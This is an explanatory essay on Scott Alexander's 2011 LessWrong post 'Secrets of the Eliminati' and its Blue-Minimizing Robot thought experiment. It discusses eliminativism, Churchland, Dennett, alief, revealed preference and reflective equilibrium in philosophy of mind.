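# "Secrets of the Eliminati": Yvain on eliminativism and preferences

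## The 2011 post and the robot it builds on

"Secrets of the Eliminati" is a short essay in the philosophy of mind that Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, published on July 20, 2011, on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It is about whether people have beliefs and goals as everyday talk assumes, as definite items in the head that cause their behavior. The title puns on eliminativism, the view that some or all of these everyday mental states do not exist. Alexander later became much better known for the blog Slate Star Codex. *The Library of Scott Alexandria*, a 2015 reading list by the LessWrong user RobbBB, includes the essay among Alexander's best early work.

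Yvain argues, roughly, that if there is no soul, a goal is either made of smaller parts, as a planning program's goal is made of lines of code, or something we should stop talking about. He thinks only the second option is open for some systems, because nothing inside them corresponds to the goal that an observer sees in their behavior, and he suspects that people are often like this. For example, a man who would run from a burning building may have no interest in paying to have his body frozen for later revival. Yvain sees no single attitude to death behind both facts, only tendencies to act differently in different situations. In his view, "preference" is a label for this pattern of behavior, not its cause. If the word is worth saving, he would keep it for tendencies in "reflective equilibrium", roughly those that a person still endorses after bringing their judgments into agreement with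 one another. He holds all this fairly loosely. In a comment under *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the last post of the same series, he explains that he avoids language implying that beliefs exist because he is unsure, not because he has strong opinions on the matter.

The series began earlier that July with Yvain's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) and is named after it. At the end of that post, he plans to start with behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains conduct by stimulus and reward, because it was one of the earliest theories to treat people as "behavior-executors". He uses this term for systems that carry out a program or a habit without aiming at any outcome. He would then cover some philosophy of mind, including a brief look at eliminativism, and explain why people feel as though they have goals and preferences, "and what to do about them". The sixteen posts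 in LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* follow this plan fairly closely. They go from reward learning in animals and people, through self-deception and the limits of introspection, to "Secrets of the Eliminati", the fifteenth post.

Yvain ends "Secrets of the Eliminati" by promising that his next post will explain connectionism, the theory that models the mind as a network of simple linked units. But the wiki's list puts the connectionism post immediately before this one. The LessWrong Wiki's much longer *All Articles*, which seems to follow the order of posting, also puts the connectionism post first. Most likely he wrote the posts in one order, published them in the other and didn't update the sentence, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

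### What a goal is supposed to explain

The robot poses a problem for goals, which we normally use along with beliefs to explain what people do. If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, we explain this by her belief that it may rain and her goal of staying dry. On this view, a belief represents how things are, and a goal represents how she would like them to be. The explanation is useful because it also predicts what she would do in cases we have not seen. If the umbrella is in the car, she will go there to get it, and if we convince her that the forecast was for another city, she will leave without it.

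A utility function is a tidier version of the same idea. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The agent then weights the numbers by how likely each outcome is and takes the action with the highest expected total:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the woman values being dry with free hands at 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. With a 30 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so she takes it. If the chance of rain drops to 10 percent, leaving it behind has an expected value of 9, so she goes without. Her action changed because her information about the weather changed, while her utility function stayed the same.

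An agent that selects its actions in this way is a utility-maximizer. (A utility function can describe an agent's choices only if they are consistent in certain respects, and people's choices often are not.) Yvain's robot lacks the link from knowledge to action that a utility-maximizer has.

### The robot

The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It runs a short program that moves it forward a set distance and sweeps the camera around. As it sweeps, it computes the average red, green and blue values of the image. If the blue value is above a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the world where the blue is, and carries on.

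Anyone watching this machine would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue things. A hospital might have built it to burn away cancer cells that a surgeon has marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, "blue-minimizer" seems a fair description, and in ordinary surroundings that description predicts every shot.

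Yvain then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector, which makes a blue hologram appear in the air a few meters away. When the camera sweeps past the projector, it registers only gray, so the robot doesn't fire. When the camera registers the blue hologram, the robot fires, and the beam goes straight through. The same thing happens every time the robot returns to the room. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector instead.

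Next he fits a color-inverting lens over the camera, so that blue looks yellow and yellow looks blue. The robot now shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone, because its program has no instruction to correct for a new lens. It also has no instruction to protect the camera, so anyone not wearing blue can attach the lens safely.

Finally, Yvain makes the story about people by giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's code, so it learns about itself as an outsider would, by watching what it does, and reaches the outsider's conclusion that it is on a holy quest against blue. Even if the module learns exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot still fires at the hologram. Once the lens is fitted, the module understands that it is now shooting yellow objects. It may be horrified and ashamed, and wonder why it can no longer work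 up the will to destroy blue ones.

Yvain has the robot seek advice. Quirinus Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, tells it that robots only care about status and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The economist Robin Hanson tells it that it contains several agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to alternate days. Anna Salamon, a writer on LessWrong, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and have to learn techniques for staying focused on a goal. All three are parodies of explanations that LessWrong readers gave for why people act against their own aims. Yvain thinks each is partly true. But all three assume the robot had a goal and failed to follow it, and he thinks the mistake was calling it a blue-minimizing robot in the first place.

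### Behavior-executor or utility-maximizer

Yvain argues that revising the robot's supposed goal to fit each case is overfitting, like drawing a curve so crooked that it passes through every data point but predicts nothing about the next one. We could say, for example, that the robot minimizes whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. But the hologram and the lens each add a clause to the function, and the next trick will add a third. The program fits in a paragraph and predicts all of these cases without amendment. Yvain writes, "The robot is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." If there was a goal anywhere, it belonged to the people at the Department of Homeland Security, and the code they ended up with does not contain it.

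Commenters on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tried to find a preference that fit the robot's behavior, but their attempts mostly supported Yvain's argument. One, who agreed that the robot has no goal, thought it had at most a minimal preference for seeing blue and shooting over seeing blue and not shooting. Another replied that if the robot saw its reflection in a blue-tinted mirror, it would fire at itself. If its camera were indestructible and its gun were not, it would end up seeing blue and unable to shoot, which is the outcome it supposedly ranks lower. A later commenter suggested "see blue and *try* to shoot", but noticed that the robot would just as readily destroy the part of itself that does the trying, and was inclined to agree that goals cannot describe its behavior.

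In the same comments, Yvain explains what he would accept as a goal. He imagines a Robot-1 that really does aim to kill terrorists. If a hacker tries to reprogram it to build automobiles, it will resist, because it would then leave more terrorists alive. By "goal" he means something with that sort of stability across contexts. The blue robot has no such goal, since it would not remove the lens even if it had an arm to do so. We also can't say that its goal is to follow its program, because it would let anyone change the program.

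This is a demanding definition, and a reader versed in control theory, the engineering study of feedback systems, objected to it. In his view, a goal is the quantity that a feedback system holds near a set value. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and the robot has the goal of keeping the number of blue objects at zero. The robot is still a control system when the objects are laser-proof, even though it fails to reach its goal. Yvain accepted that the robot has goals on this definition, and restated his thesis as the claim that they are not "context-independent and reflective". That seems the right reply, though it concedes part of his position. Unlike the bolder claim that the robot has no goals at all, the narrower one does not depend on what one is prepared to call a goal, and it is the one worth applying to people.

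In a comment, Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, describes a second robot that behaves just like the first but is a utility-maximizer. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change color when shot, and ranks outcomes lower the more blue cells they contain. This robot would also fire at holograms, because its model can't represent projectors. So firing at holograms doesn't by itself show whether a machine has no goal or has a goal and a poor, fixed model of the world. Yvain knows which kind his robot is because he wrote its program, but nobody has the program for a human being, so a person who keeps firing at holograms could be either kind.

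### How intelligent is the robot?

The comparison with people is most strained at the module. It is unclear what it means to give the robot human-level intelligence if the program that moves it stays exactly as it was. One reader under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* asked whether the robot simply has two programs that never interact, one to shoot blue and one to think. Another asked whether the module can control anything, or only watch and wonder. As Yvain describes it, it can only watch. But when we call an agent intelligent, we usually mean that it can use what it knows. A person who learned how the projector worked would break it, while the robot cannot act on what its module learns.

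A related complaint is that the module has no reason to think the quest is its own. One reader wrote that if someone replaced his motor cortex (the part of the brain that drives movement) with the robot's program, he would conclude that he had lost control of his body, not that he cared about blue. A second reader pointed out that when a doctor taps her knee, she does not believe she chose to kick.

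Yvain replied with cases from neurology. When a surgeon stimulates the motor cortex and the patient's arm moves, he wrote, the patient will often supply a reason, such as an itch. Some patients whose arm is paralyzed insist that they could move it and just don't feel like it. The paralysis cases are well known, but the stimulation claim is shakier, since Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who pioneered this kind of stimulation, reported that his patients told him that he, not they, had moved their hand. The paralyzed patients still show that a person can sincerely offer a reason that had nothing to do with what their body did, though they don't show that reasons ordinarily work this way.

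Yvain told the reader who asked about control that the robot is a metaphor for people, and that he would argue that thoughts and words are a byproduct of the processes that determine behavior. His example is a man deciding where to eat. Hidden processes select the sandwich chain Subway because they have detected that its food is low in calories. They produce the sentence "I should go to Subway tonight because it's low calorie" only afterward, and it is useful when a friend asks.

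Even if that is right, and the verbal commentary is an afterthought in both cases, the man differs from the robot because he is acting on what he knows. In the sandwich case, the information about calories reached whatever made the decision, and if the man had heard that the food was fattening, he might well have gone somewhere else. Nothing anyone tells the robot's module affects where the laser points.

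So the objection seriously weakens the robot as a model of a whole person, but much less as a model of some human behavior. "Secrets of the Eliminati" describes a man who is certain there are no ghosts but is still uneasy in a haunted house. While the stairs keep creaking, he is in something like the module's position. The robot story also shows that behavior can look thoroughly goal-directed, even to an intelligent observer with a lifetime of evidence, when the mechanism producing it contains no goal. This possibility doesn't depend on the module's powers. How much human behavior is like that depends on how often people's knowledge affects what they do, which can't be estimated from a thought experiment in which knowledge never affects behavior.

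## Whether beliefs and goals can be reduced or should be dropped

"Secrets of the Eliminati" opens with the choice between reducing mental states to smaller parts and no longer talking about them. A utility-maximizing AI's goals can be reduced because they are lines of code, but the blue-minimizing robot has no line of code for a goal. Yvain says philosophers are still arguing over whether people are like the robot in this respect. He calls the two sides reductionists and eliminativists, and mentions a third school, the revisionists, whom he describes as "wishy-washy half-and-half people".

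The contrast between the two machines is less sharp than it looks. A line of code that gives winning a high value is a goal only because the rest of the program uses it to choose moves. Functionalism builds on this point. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among causes and effects, and Yvain's two choices leave it out. A functionalist can deny that the soul exists, expect no particular line of code or group of neurons to be the goal, and still talk about goals.

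### What eliminativists deny

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* distinguishes reductionism from eliminativism by what happens when a better theory replaces an old one. When physicists learned that light is electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many ideas about light, but nobody concluded that there is no light. Reductionists expect something similar for beliefs and goals. But nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit, so we concluded that demons do not exist. Eliminativists expect us to conclude the same about beliefs, and perhaps every other everyday mental state, because they think an accurate account of the mind will contain nothing like them "at any level of analysis".

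Revisionism is the middle view, that science will keep part of folk psychology (the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and goals), correct much of it and drop the rest. The line between correction and elimination is also hard to draw. Ramsey, Stich and Garon point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that Ptolemy's planets don't exist, whereas phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things, doesn't exist. They know of no general rule that separates the two cases and call the decision a judgment call. So people who hold the middle view deserve more respect than Yvain gives them.

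Yvain writes that eliminativists want to prove that humans have nothing like goals "until you start looking at high level abstractions". If goals do appear at a high level, they exist at some level of analysis, which the philosophers' eliminativism denies. His wording therefore puts him close to reductionists and revisionists, who could accept the sentence.

The advice to stop talking about goals is closer to a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses separately, that a category can pick out real things but be no use to science. Weeds are real, for example, but botanists have no use for the category because it depends on what gardeners dislike and cuts across natural groups of plants. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that "emotion" is similar, since automatic reactions such as fear probably depend on very different mechanisms from jealousy or shame. According to the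 encyclopedia, this view isn't true eliminativism, because the things in the category exist. Yvain's view of attitudes to death fits here fairly well. He denies only that whatever happens in a man who flees a fire also decides what the man does about old age.

### Churchland's argument

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the classic argument for the stronger view in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). His first premise is that folk psychology is an empirical theory and could therefore be false. We use its laws constantly, though we rarely state them. One is that someone who hopes something is true will be pleased to discover that it is. Another is that someone who wants an outcome, believes a certain act will produce it and is able to perform that act will do it, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another strategy. Churchland compares these laws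 to those of physics. Physical laws use numbers to relate masses and forces, while the laws of folk psychology relate beliefs and desires using propositions, the things that people believe or desire to be true.

The second premise is that this theory has a terrible record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run. It has hardly improved in over two thousand years, and Churchland thinks we explain each other's behavior only negligibly better than Sophocles did. It is also applied to fewer things than it once was, since people used to explain what the wind and the sea did by saying they were angry. Finally, it isn't connected to biology and neuroscience, which are connected to chemistry and physics.

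Churchland notes that alchemy was in a similar state when modern chemistry took shape, and that chemists dropped its spirits rather than find a place for them among the elements. He concludes that we should take seriously the possibility of eliminating beliefs and desires, and says he can insist on nothing stronger for now. The philosopher William Lycan likewise observes that even eliminativism's supporters offer it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

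The second premise is the weak one. Critics reply that a theory can be incomplete without being false, and this seems right for most of Churchland's list. Folk psychology doesn't explain how the fielder catches the ball, but it may still be right about why he wanted to. Learning is a harder case, because infants and animals learn without language, while folk psychology describes thought in terms of things that sentences express. This suggests that beliefs are at most part of the explanation, which is a reason to revise folk psychology rather than drop it.

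Yvain comes to eliminativism through behaviorism, which he calls "one of the first and most successful eliminationist theories" because it explains conduct without mentioning what anyone believes. This has an advantage over Churchland's case, which rests on a neuroscience that did not yet exist. But a behaviorist need not be an eliminativist. Logical behaviorists took statements about beliefs to be statements about how people are disposed to behave, and many of those are true. Yvain's "tendencies" are dispositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that beliefs are dispositional states among the objections to eliminativism.

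### Beliefs in a connectionist network

Yvain calls connectionism the most modern and exciting theory of this kind, but leaves it for another post. Ramsey and colleagues had already set out the argument he needs. They say that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate items, each of which has a meaning and can cause things by itself. Suppose Alice wants to send e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would take her to the office. We assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go, and that the other may have played no part. Similarly, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

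They then built a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by connections of adjustable strength. They coded 16 sentences as strings of ones and zeros. Some were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and some were false, such as "Fish have legs". A learning algorithm adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set.

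Each of this network's answers depends on many connections, and each connection contributes to many answers, so no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored belief was active while another was idle. The researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' connections differed in many places, and no particular group of those differences was the belief that fish have eggs.

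Ramsey and colleagues claim only that if models like these turn out to be right about human memory, then there are no beliefs. They concede that finding a hidden code with a separate item for each sentence would seriously undermine their argument. Some later critics argued that careful analysis can pick out the relevant pieces of stored information. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that folk psychology never required separate pieces. This second reply is persuasive, because many people with two good reasons to go to the office would shrug if asked which one got them there, and would not conclude that they had no reasons.

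Even if the argument works, it gives Yvain little help. Yvain's examples are about how consistently a system behaves, which is a separate question from how it stores information. The network has no separate beliefs, yet it gives the same answer about dogs every time. A conventional program that stores each belief separately could still contradict itself if it consulted different items in different situations.

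### The haunted house

Yvain's clearest example about belief is the rationalist who knows that there are no ghosts but is uncomfortable in a haunted house. Suppose his head contains a variable called "belief in ghosts" that is either zero or one. It seems to be zero when he talks to the Skeptics Association and one when he runs from a creaky staircase at midnight. He has learned nothing about ghosts in between, so the change is hard to explain.

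Yvain explains the man's behavior without a variable for belief in ghosts. He explains the two behaviors separately, by reinforcement, in which rewards make a behavior more likely and punishments make it less likely. Thinking "I don't believe in ghosts" makes the man feel intelligent and modern, so he keeps thinking it. Staying near the staircase makes him afraid, so he leaves. Neither behavior depends on a stored opinion about ghosts, so they cannot contradict each other.

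This account takes the fear for granted. The man presumably ignores the same creak in his own house, so something in him must connect this house with ghosts, and that is at least a little like a belief. The account also treats the man's skepticism as a habit that flatters him, though he may well have reached it by looking at the evidence. One reader wrote that he would run because he did *not* think the noise came from a ghost, since ghosts don't exist and so can't hurt him.

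The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, explains such cases without giving up the concept of belief. One example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet out from the canyon's rim. Visitors would not step onto it if they doubted that it would hold, but some of them cling to the sides. Gendler says that they believe the walkway is safe but "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" An alief is a bundle of an associated appearance, feeling and impulse to act, which the surroundings can trigger whatever the person believes. Gendler also describes borrowing cash from a friend after leaving her wallet at home. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she rummaged in her bag for it to put the money in.

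She can hardly have forgotten that the wallet was missing, since she was talking about it at the time. She wasn't deceiving anyone either, or checking just in case. Gendler also gives tests for belief: what a person says when asked, how they would bet, what they infer from their other beliefs, and how they behave overall.

By these tests, the man in the haunted house does not believe in ghosts. He would bet against them, and he wouldn't pay an exorcist before buying an old house. If he saw convincing evidence of a ghost, his bets, his purchases and his talks to the Skeptics Association would probably all change together. A single belief explains this, whereas Yvain needs a separate history of rewards for each behavior. Only his flight from the staircase doesn't fit the belief, and an alief can explain it.

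Gendler's version therefore seems better, though Albahari (2014), who accepts alief as a real category, thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. Gendler also mentions a messier kind of case, Eric Schwitzgebel's "in-between beliefs", in which someone neither quite believes a thing nor quite fails to, perhaps because their attitude varies with context and mood. Yvain's description would fit a case like this, such as a man whose bets also changed at midnight.

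### Goals at a high level of abstraction

Several readers objected that something can be real even if it appears only at a high level of description. One compared preferences to a red pixel in a JPEG image. The format stores blocks of pixels as mixtures of wave patterns, so no single bit holds the color of one pixel, but the pixel is still red. Another reader noted that economists talk about dollars without thinking they are fundamental.

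A reader also disputed Yvain's claim that nothing in the robot's program looks remotely like a goal, since the instruction to fire when blue passes a threshold looks at least remotely like one. Someone replied that we could amplify the camera's blue signal and send it straight to the laser, so that brighter blue produces a stronger beam. The robot would then seem to have about the same goal without a threshold test. This suggests that we can't settle whether a machine has a goal by looking for a line of code.

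Churchland warns that the defense of goals as high-level facts could also rescue almost any failed theory. He imagines an alchemist who, faced with modern chemistry, redefines the spirit of mercury as a functional state, namely whatever disposes a substance to shine, melt when heated and so on. On this definition the spirit exists, and no discovery about atoms can show otherwise. A defender of goals therefore has to show that they are more useful to us than the alchemist's spirits were.

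Yvain himself gives a good reason to think so. In an earlier post in the series, he explains how he predicts the computer's moves in the strategy game Civilization IV. He has never seen its code, and couldn't work out its next move by hand if he had. But he assumes that it wants to win, so he doesn't leave a city undefended on its border, and he expects it to build pikemen if he builds too many mounted units. No one could predict the actions of Barack Obama, then the US president, from the state of his neurons either, but Yvain was confident that Obama would not nuke Toronto the next day, because it would work against his goals. Yvain treats this way of predicting behavior as a convenient simplification. In his view, we model people as utility-maximizers because modeling them as behavior-executors is hopelessly difficult, and we go wrong when their behavior departs from the supposed goal.

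Dennett draws a friendlier conclusion from the same kind of success. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behavior we can sometimes explain and predict by crediting them with beliefs and other such states. He calls this approach the intentional stance. He used to call his position instrumentalism, which suggests that beliefs are only a useful fiction. Stephen Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to consider the label "a tactical error", since he had always been a sort of realist.

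*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett's example is ten rows of ninety dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white with some random errors. Describing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, listing their positions takes 90 bits, at ten bits each, and the rule for the blocks adds perhaps a few dozen more. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer shortens the description. Dennett thinks that beliefs are real in the way that centers of gravity are, as abstractions that help us describe real forces. He places this "mild realism" between the view of Jerry Fodor, who expects to find beliefs in the brain as formulas in an inner language, and that of Churchland.

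If Dennett is right, the fact that goals appear only when we generalize about behavior is no argument against them. But his test is lenient, and "blue-minimizer" probably passes it as long as the robot stays in ordinary surroundings. We reject that description because the program describes the robot better, and nobody has a comparable description of a human being. The reader with the jpeg mainly demanded one, writing "Show me the model." He predicts people by imagining that they have preferences, which works most of the time, and he will stop when an eliminativist gives him a model that reliably predicts better.

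Yvain's tendencies are not yet such a model. A list with one tendency for each situation is like the dot-by-dot description, because it correctly describes the cases it includes but doesn't help us predict the next one. Yvain found the same fault in attempts to patch the robot's goal. To avoid it, he needs a rule that generates the tendencies, and his candidate is reinforcement. Reinforcement explains the staircase fairly well but has more trouble with Toronto, since no president has ever launched a nuclear attack on the city and learned from the consequences.

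### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

A common objection to eliminativism is that nobody can consistently assert it. If we can only sincerely assert what we believe, then someone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. A reader of the post made a similar point as a joke. Yvain had written that eliminativists "want to prove" something about humans, and the reader suggested that he surely meant they take actions which tend to result in proving it.

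Churchland replies that the complaint assumes a link between assertion and belief that is part of the theory in dispute. He borrows a comparison from his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century might have argued that a person who denies the existence of vital spirit refutes himself, because if he is right, he has no vital spirit, so he is dead and his words are meaningless. The argument fails because it assumes that living things need vital spirit. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the eliminativist still has to explain what people are doing when they assert things, if they aren't expressing beliefs.

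Yvain is less exposed to the charge, because he complains only that a stored belief in ghosts leaves the man's behavior mysterious, which is weaker than denying that beliefs exist. But he can't quite do without the language of desire. He writes that people guess at their opinions about death by looking at their own behavior, and that if they desire consistency, as most do, they may change some of their other behaviors to match. The desire for consistency here explains why people bring their behavior in one situation into line with their behavior in another, rather than just labeling a pattern in what they do.

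## Preferences as tendencies that survive reflection

Yvain's account of preference began when a reader asked how people could get a more accurate picture of their true preferences. He replied that he didn't think people had true preferences, only different tendencies in different situations, which we sort afterward and call preferences.

Yvain gives the example of eating dinner at six every day for a week. He can sum this up by saying that he prefers to eat at six, but the summary only describes the seven dinners, so it can't have caused any of them. In the same way, a rainy week doesn't cause the rain on Tuesday.

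This is right if the seven dinners are all we know about, but we usually mean more than that by "preference". One reader asked whether he could say he preferred dinner at six if he slept better after eating at six than at eight. Suppose he eats at six for that reason, while his neighbor eats at six because the canteen opens then. They have the same record of dinners, but if the canteen starts opening at eight instead, only the neighbor will start eating at eight. Something about the two men already differs before the hours change, and "preference" is a reasonable name for it. Yvain's complaint is fair only when we infer a preference from the record and then use it to explain that same record.

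### The burning building

A revealed preference is one we infer from people's choices, whatever they say. Yvain discusses an argument that uses this idea against people who decline cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. According to the argument, you would try hard to escape a burning building, so you must strongly dislike death. You are therefore lying when you say you accept death as a natural part of life, and you violate your own revealed preference by not signing up for cryonics. You probably just want to fit in.

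Yvain answers that not signing up for cryonics is also a choice, and reveals a preference just as running does. We could equally argue that people who decline cryonics don't much fear death and so have no reason to run from the fire. He thinks almost nobody would take this seriously. Both arguments assume that people have an underlying utility function with a single term for death, and that this function guides every decision. Yvain thinks it explains more to say that a fire triggers fleeing, while the thought of dying in old age does not trigger buying cryonics.

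The mirror image shows that the original argument is bad, but not that there is no single term for death, because someone with such a term could easily leave the building and still decline cryonics. Suppose a woman values survival at 1,000, and leaving the building raises her chance of it from 10 to 90 percent. Leaving is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 to her. If she gives cryonics a 1 percent chance of working, signing up is worth only 10, and she will decline if the fees and paperwork bother her more than that. One reader had similar reasons, as he was skeptical of cryonics and couldn't have afforded it anyway.

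Other readers thought that people flee because burning hurts, which still assumes a real preference, but one about pain. Pain can't be the full explanation, since, as someone pointed out, most people would also try to avoid a painless murder. Dying of old age isn't easy either, because it often ends in pneumonia, with the lungs filling with fluid.

Another suggestion is that a person has several real preferences. They may want to live, to conform and to put things off. In the fire, the wish to live is more or less the only one that affects what they do. When they consider cryonics, the other two work against it and may outweigh it.

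Another possible explanation is that people's attitudes to death depend on how near it is. One reader thought most people's attitude was "not today", meaning that they accept death in principle but want it as late as possible. Another added that many people praise death when it is far off, but far fewer do when it is near. If people simply care less about distant events, they still have one preference, discounted for delay. But if near and distant death trigger separate ways of thinking that never interact, this explanation restates Yvain's view.

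The best evidence for Yvain would be people who want to live, expect cryonics to work and can pay for it, but still don't sign up. One reader came close to this. Thinking about old age made this reader want to flee but didn't lead them to buy cryonics, and they suspected that if it had, they would have found the money by now. Yvain's description fits this reader well, but it fits someone who looked into cryonics and decided it wouldn't work much less well.

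### The cookie and the astronaut

In the earlier post where he discusses Civilization IV, Yvain gives a test for telling an urge from a preference. He imagines that he is on a diet and tempted by a cookie in front of him. If instead there were only a red button that would teleport a cookie from the store into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would gladly press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, though he would then eat fewer of them. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset when he remembered.

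Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, is different in all three respects. He would press a button that made him an astronaut, but not one that removed the wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the applications to astronaut school, he would be angry later. Yvain concludes that Timmy's wish behaves to some degree like a genuine preference because it is stable across changes of context, whereas the urge to eat a cookie depends on having the cookie there.

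These tests don't always give the same answer, however. A smoker who is trying to quit would press the green button, but he might well press the red one too, and be furious with whoever hid his cigarettes. He may walk a mile in the rain to buy more, which looks at least as goal-directed as anything Timmy does. The main reason not to call the craving a preference is that he would rather be rid of it. One reader drew the same distinction, saying that he wouldn't press a button to remove his desire for peace on earth, but that if he "wanted" heroin, he would press a button to remove that desire and consider the problem solved.

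Whether someone welcomes a desire can also change within a day. Another reader noted that a desire to read the website TV Tropes might be unwelcome before a job interview but welcome afterward, when it is time to unwind. Whether people want to keep a desire depends on what else they want, so we can't judge desires one at a time.

### Bob's sentences

Yvain's positive proposal, in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, takes this into account. He imagines asking Bob what punishment would be fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. Once Bob has forgotten the question, Yvain asks about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and Bob says five years. If Yvain waits and asks again, he gets the same answers. Per dollar stolen, the homeless man's sentence is 2,000 times as long.

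Yvain then shows Bob both numbers. Bob could say he really believes poor people deserve harsher penalties. More likely, he says he must have been prejudiced and gives two new numbers, with more jail time for the greater theft.

Yvain guesses that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels and proposes a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. Anything that affects the feeling, including hunger, will then affect the sentence. With enough data, we could fit an equation to Bob's answers, which might have terms for the amount stolen, the thief's net worth, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his local team recently won the pennant. This equation might predict Bob very well, and it would be what he prefers by the standard of revealed preference. But Bob would be horrified to see it, and Yvain thinks he would have brain surgery to remove it if he could. As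 with the green button, this is why Yvain is reluctant to call the equation a preference.

Yvain would rather say that Bob tends to give one answer about the homeless man and another about the manager, and that he also has tendencies toward consistency, fairness and compassion. People consciously endorse these last three, probably because they are socially useful. A police chief who admitted to letting a thief go because they were friends would soon lose the job. When tendencies conflict, Bob can keep the ones he endorses more strongly and edit the others. Yvain says that a tendency that has reached reflective equilibrium in this way is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get", but that it still won't automatically motivate anyone.

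Some readers defended Bob. One, who worked for a hedge fund manager, pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured the same thing, he might keep both sentences after reflection because he thinks armed robbery is worse than fraud. So we can't tell from the equation alone which of his tendencies are prejudices, and we have to ask him.

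### Reflective equilibrium in philosophy

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, without naming it, as a way to justify rules of logic. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he says we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. For example, a gambler may feel that red is due after a long run of black. Once he sees that this conflicts with the rule that each spin is independent of the last, he gives up the inference and keeps the rule.

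John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it for ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, we revise our principles and judgments to fit each other, taking account of relevant arguments and theories, until the two agree. In an example from an earlier version of the entry, many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, while nobody changes race. A rule that gives less care to the old can therefore treat everyone alike over a whole life, and some people change their minds about rationing by age.

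Rawls begins with judgments from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. He would probably also exclude judgments Bob makes while hungry. Yvain has no such filter, and he starts from tendencies instead of judgments. When a reader asked why he wrote "tendency" instead of "intuition", he said he had no particular agenda, but that to him "intuition" implies a belief and "tendency" implies an action.

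Critics of the method say that a person's judgments could all agree with one another and still be wrong. Someone who starts with the conviction that killing at random is a duty might still hold it in equilibrium. This objection matters a great deal if we want to know what is right, but less if we want to know what someone prefers, since people can have terrible preferences. It applies to Yvain only because he wants to use the method for both purposes, and calls it a powerful justification for morality.

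### A bet against consistency

Bob changed his answers because they were inconsistent. One common argument for consistency is the Dutch book, a set of bets that someone with inconsistent beliefs will accept and is certain to lose on. Yvain imagines that he gives a weighted coin a 66 percent chance of heads and also a 66 percent chance of tails. If we treat 66 percent as two-thirds, he should be willing to win $1 on heads and lose $2 on tails, because (2/3 × $1) − (1/3 × $2) = 0. For the same reason, he should be willing to win $1 on tails and lose $2 on heads. If he takes both bets, this happens:

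| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on tails | −$2 | +$1 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

He loses a dollar either way. (The post accidentally swaps the players at the end and has him gain it.)

But the Dutch book works only if he bets according to his beliefs. Suppose he thinks heads has a 66 percent chance but refuses even to risk $1.50 to win $1, a bet on which he should expect to make about 17 cents. Then nobody can take his money, because he is, in his words, "literally too stupid to be tricked effectively". Yvain says people have shown time after time that they can refuse such bets without correcting their probabilities, although one might expect them to need accurate beliefs to know which bets to refuse.

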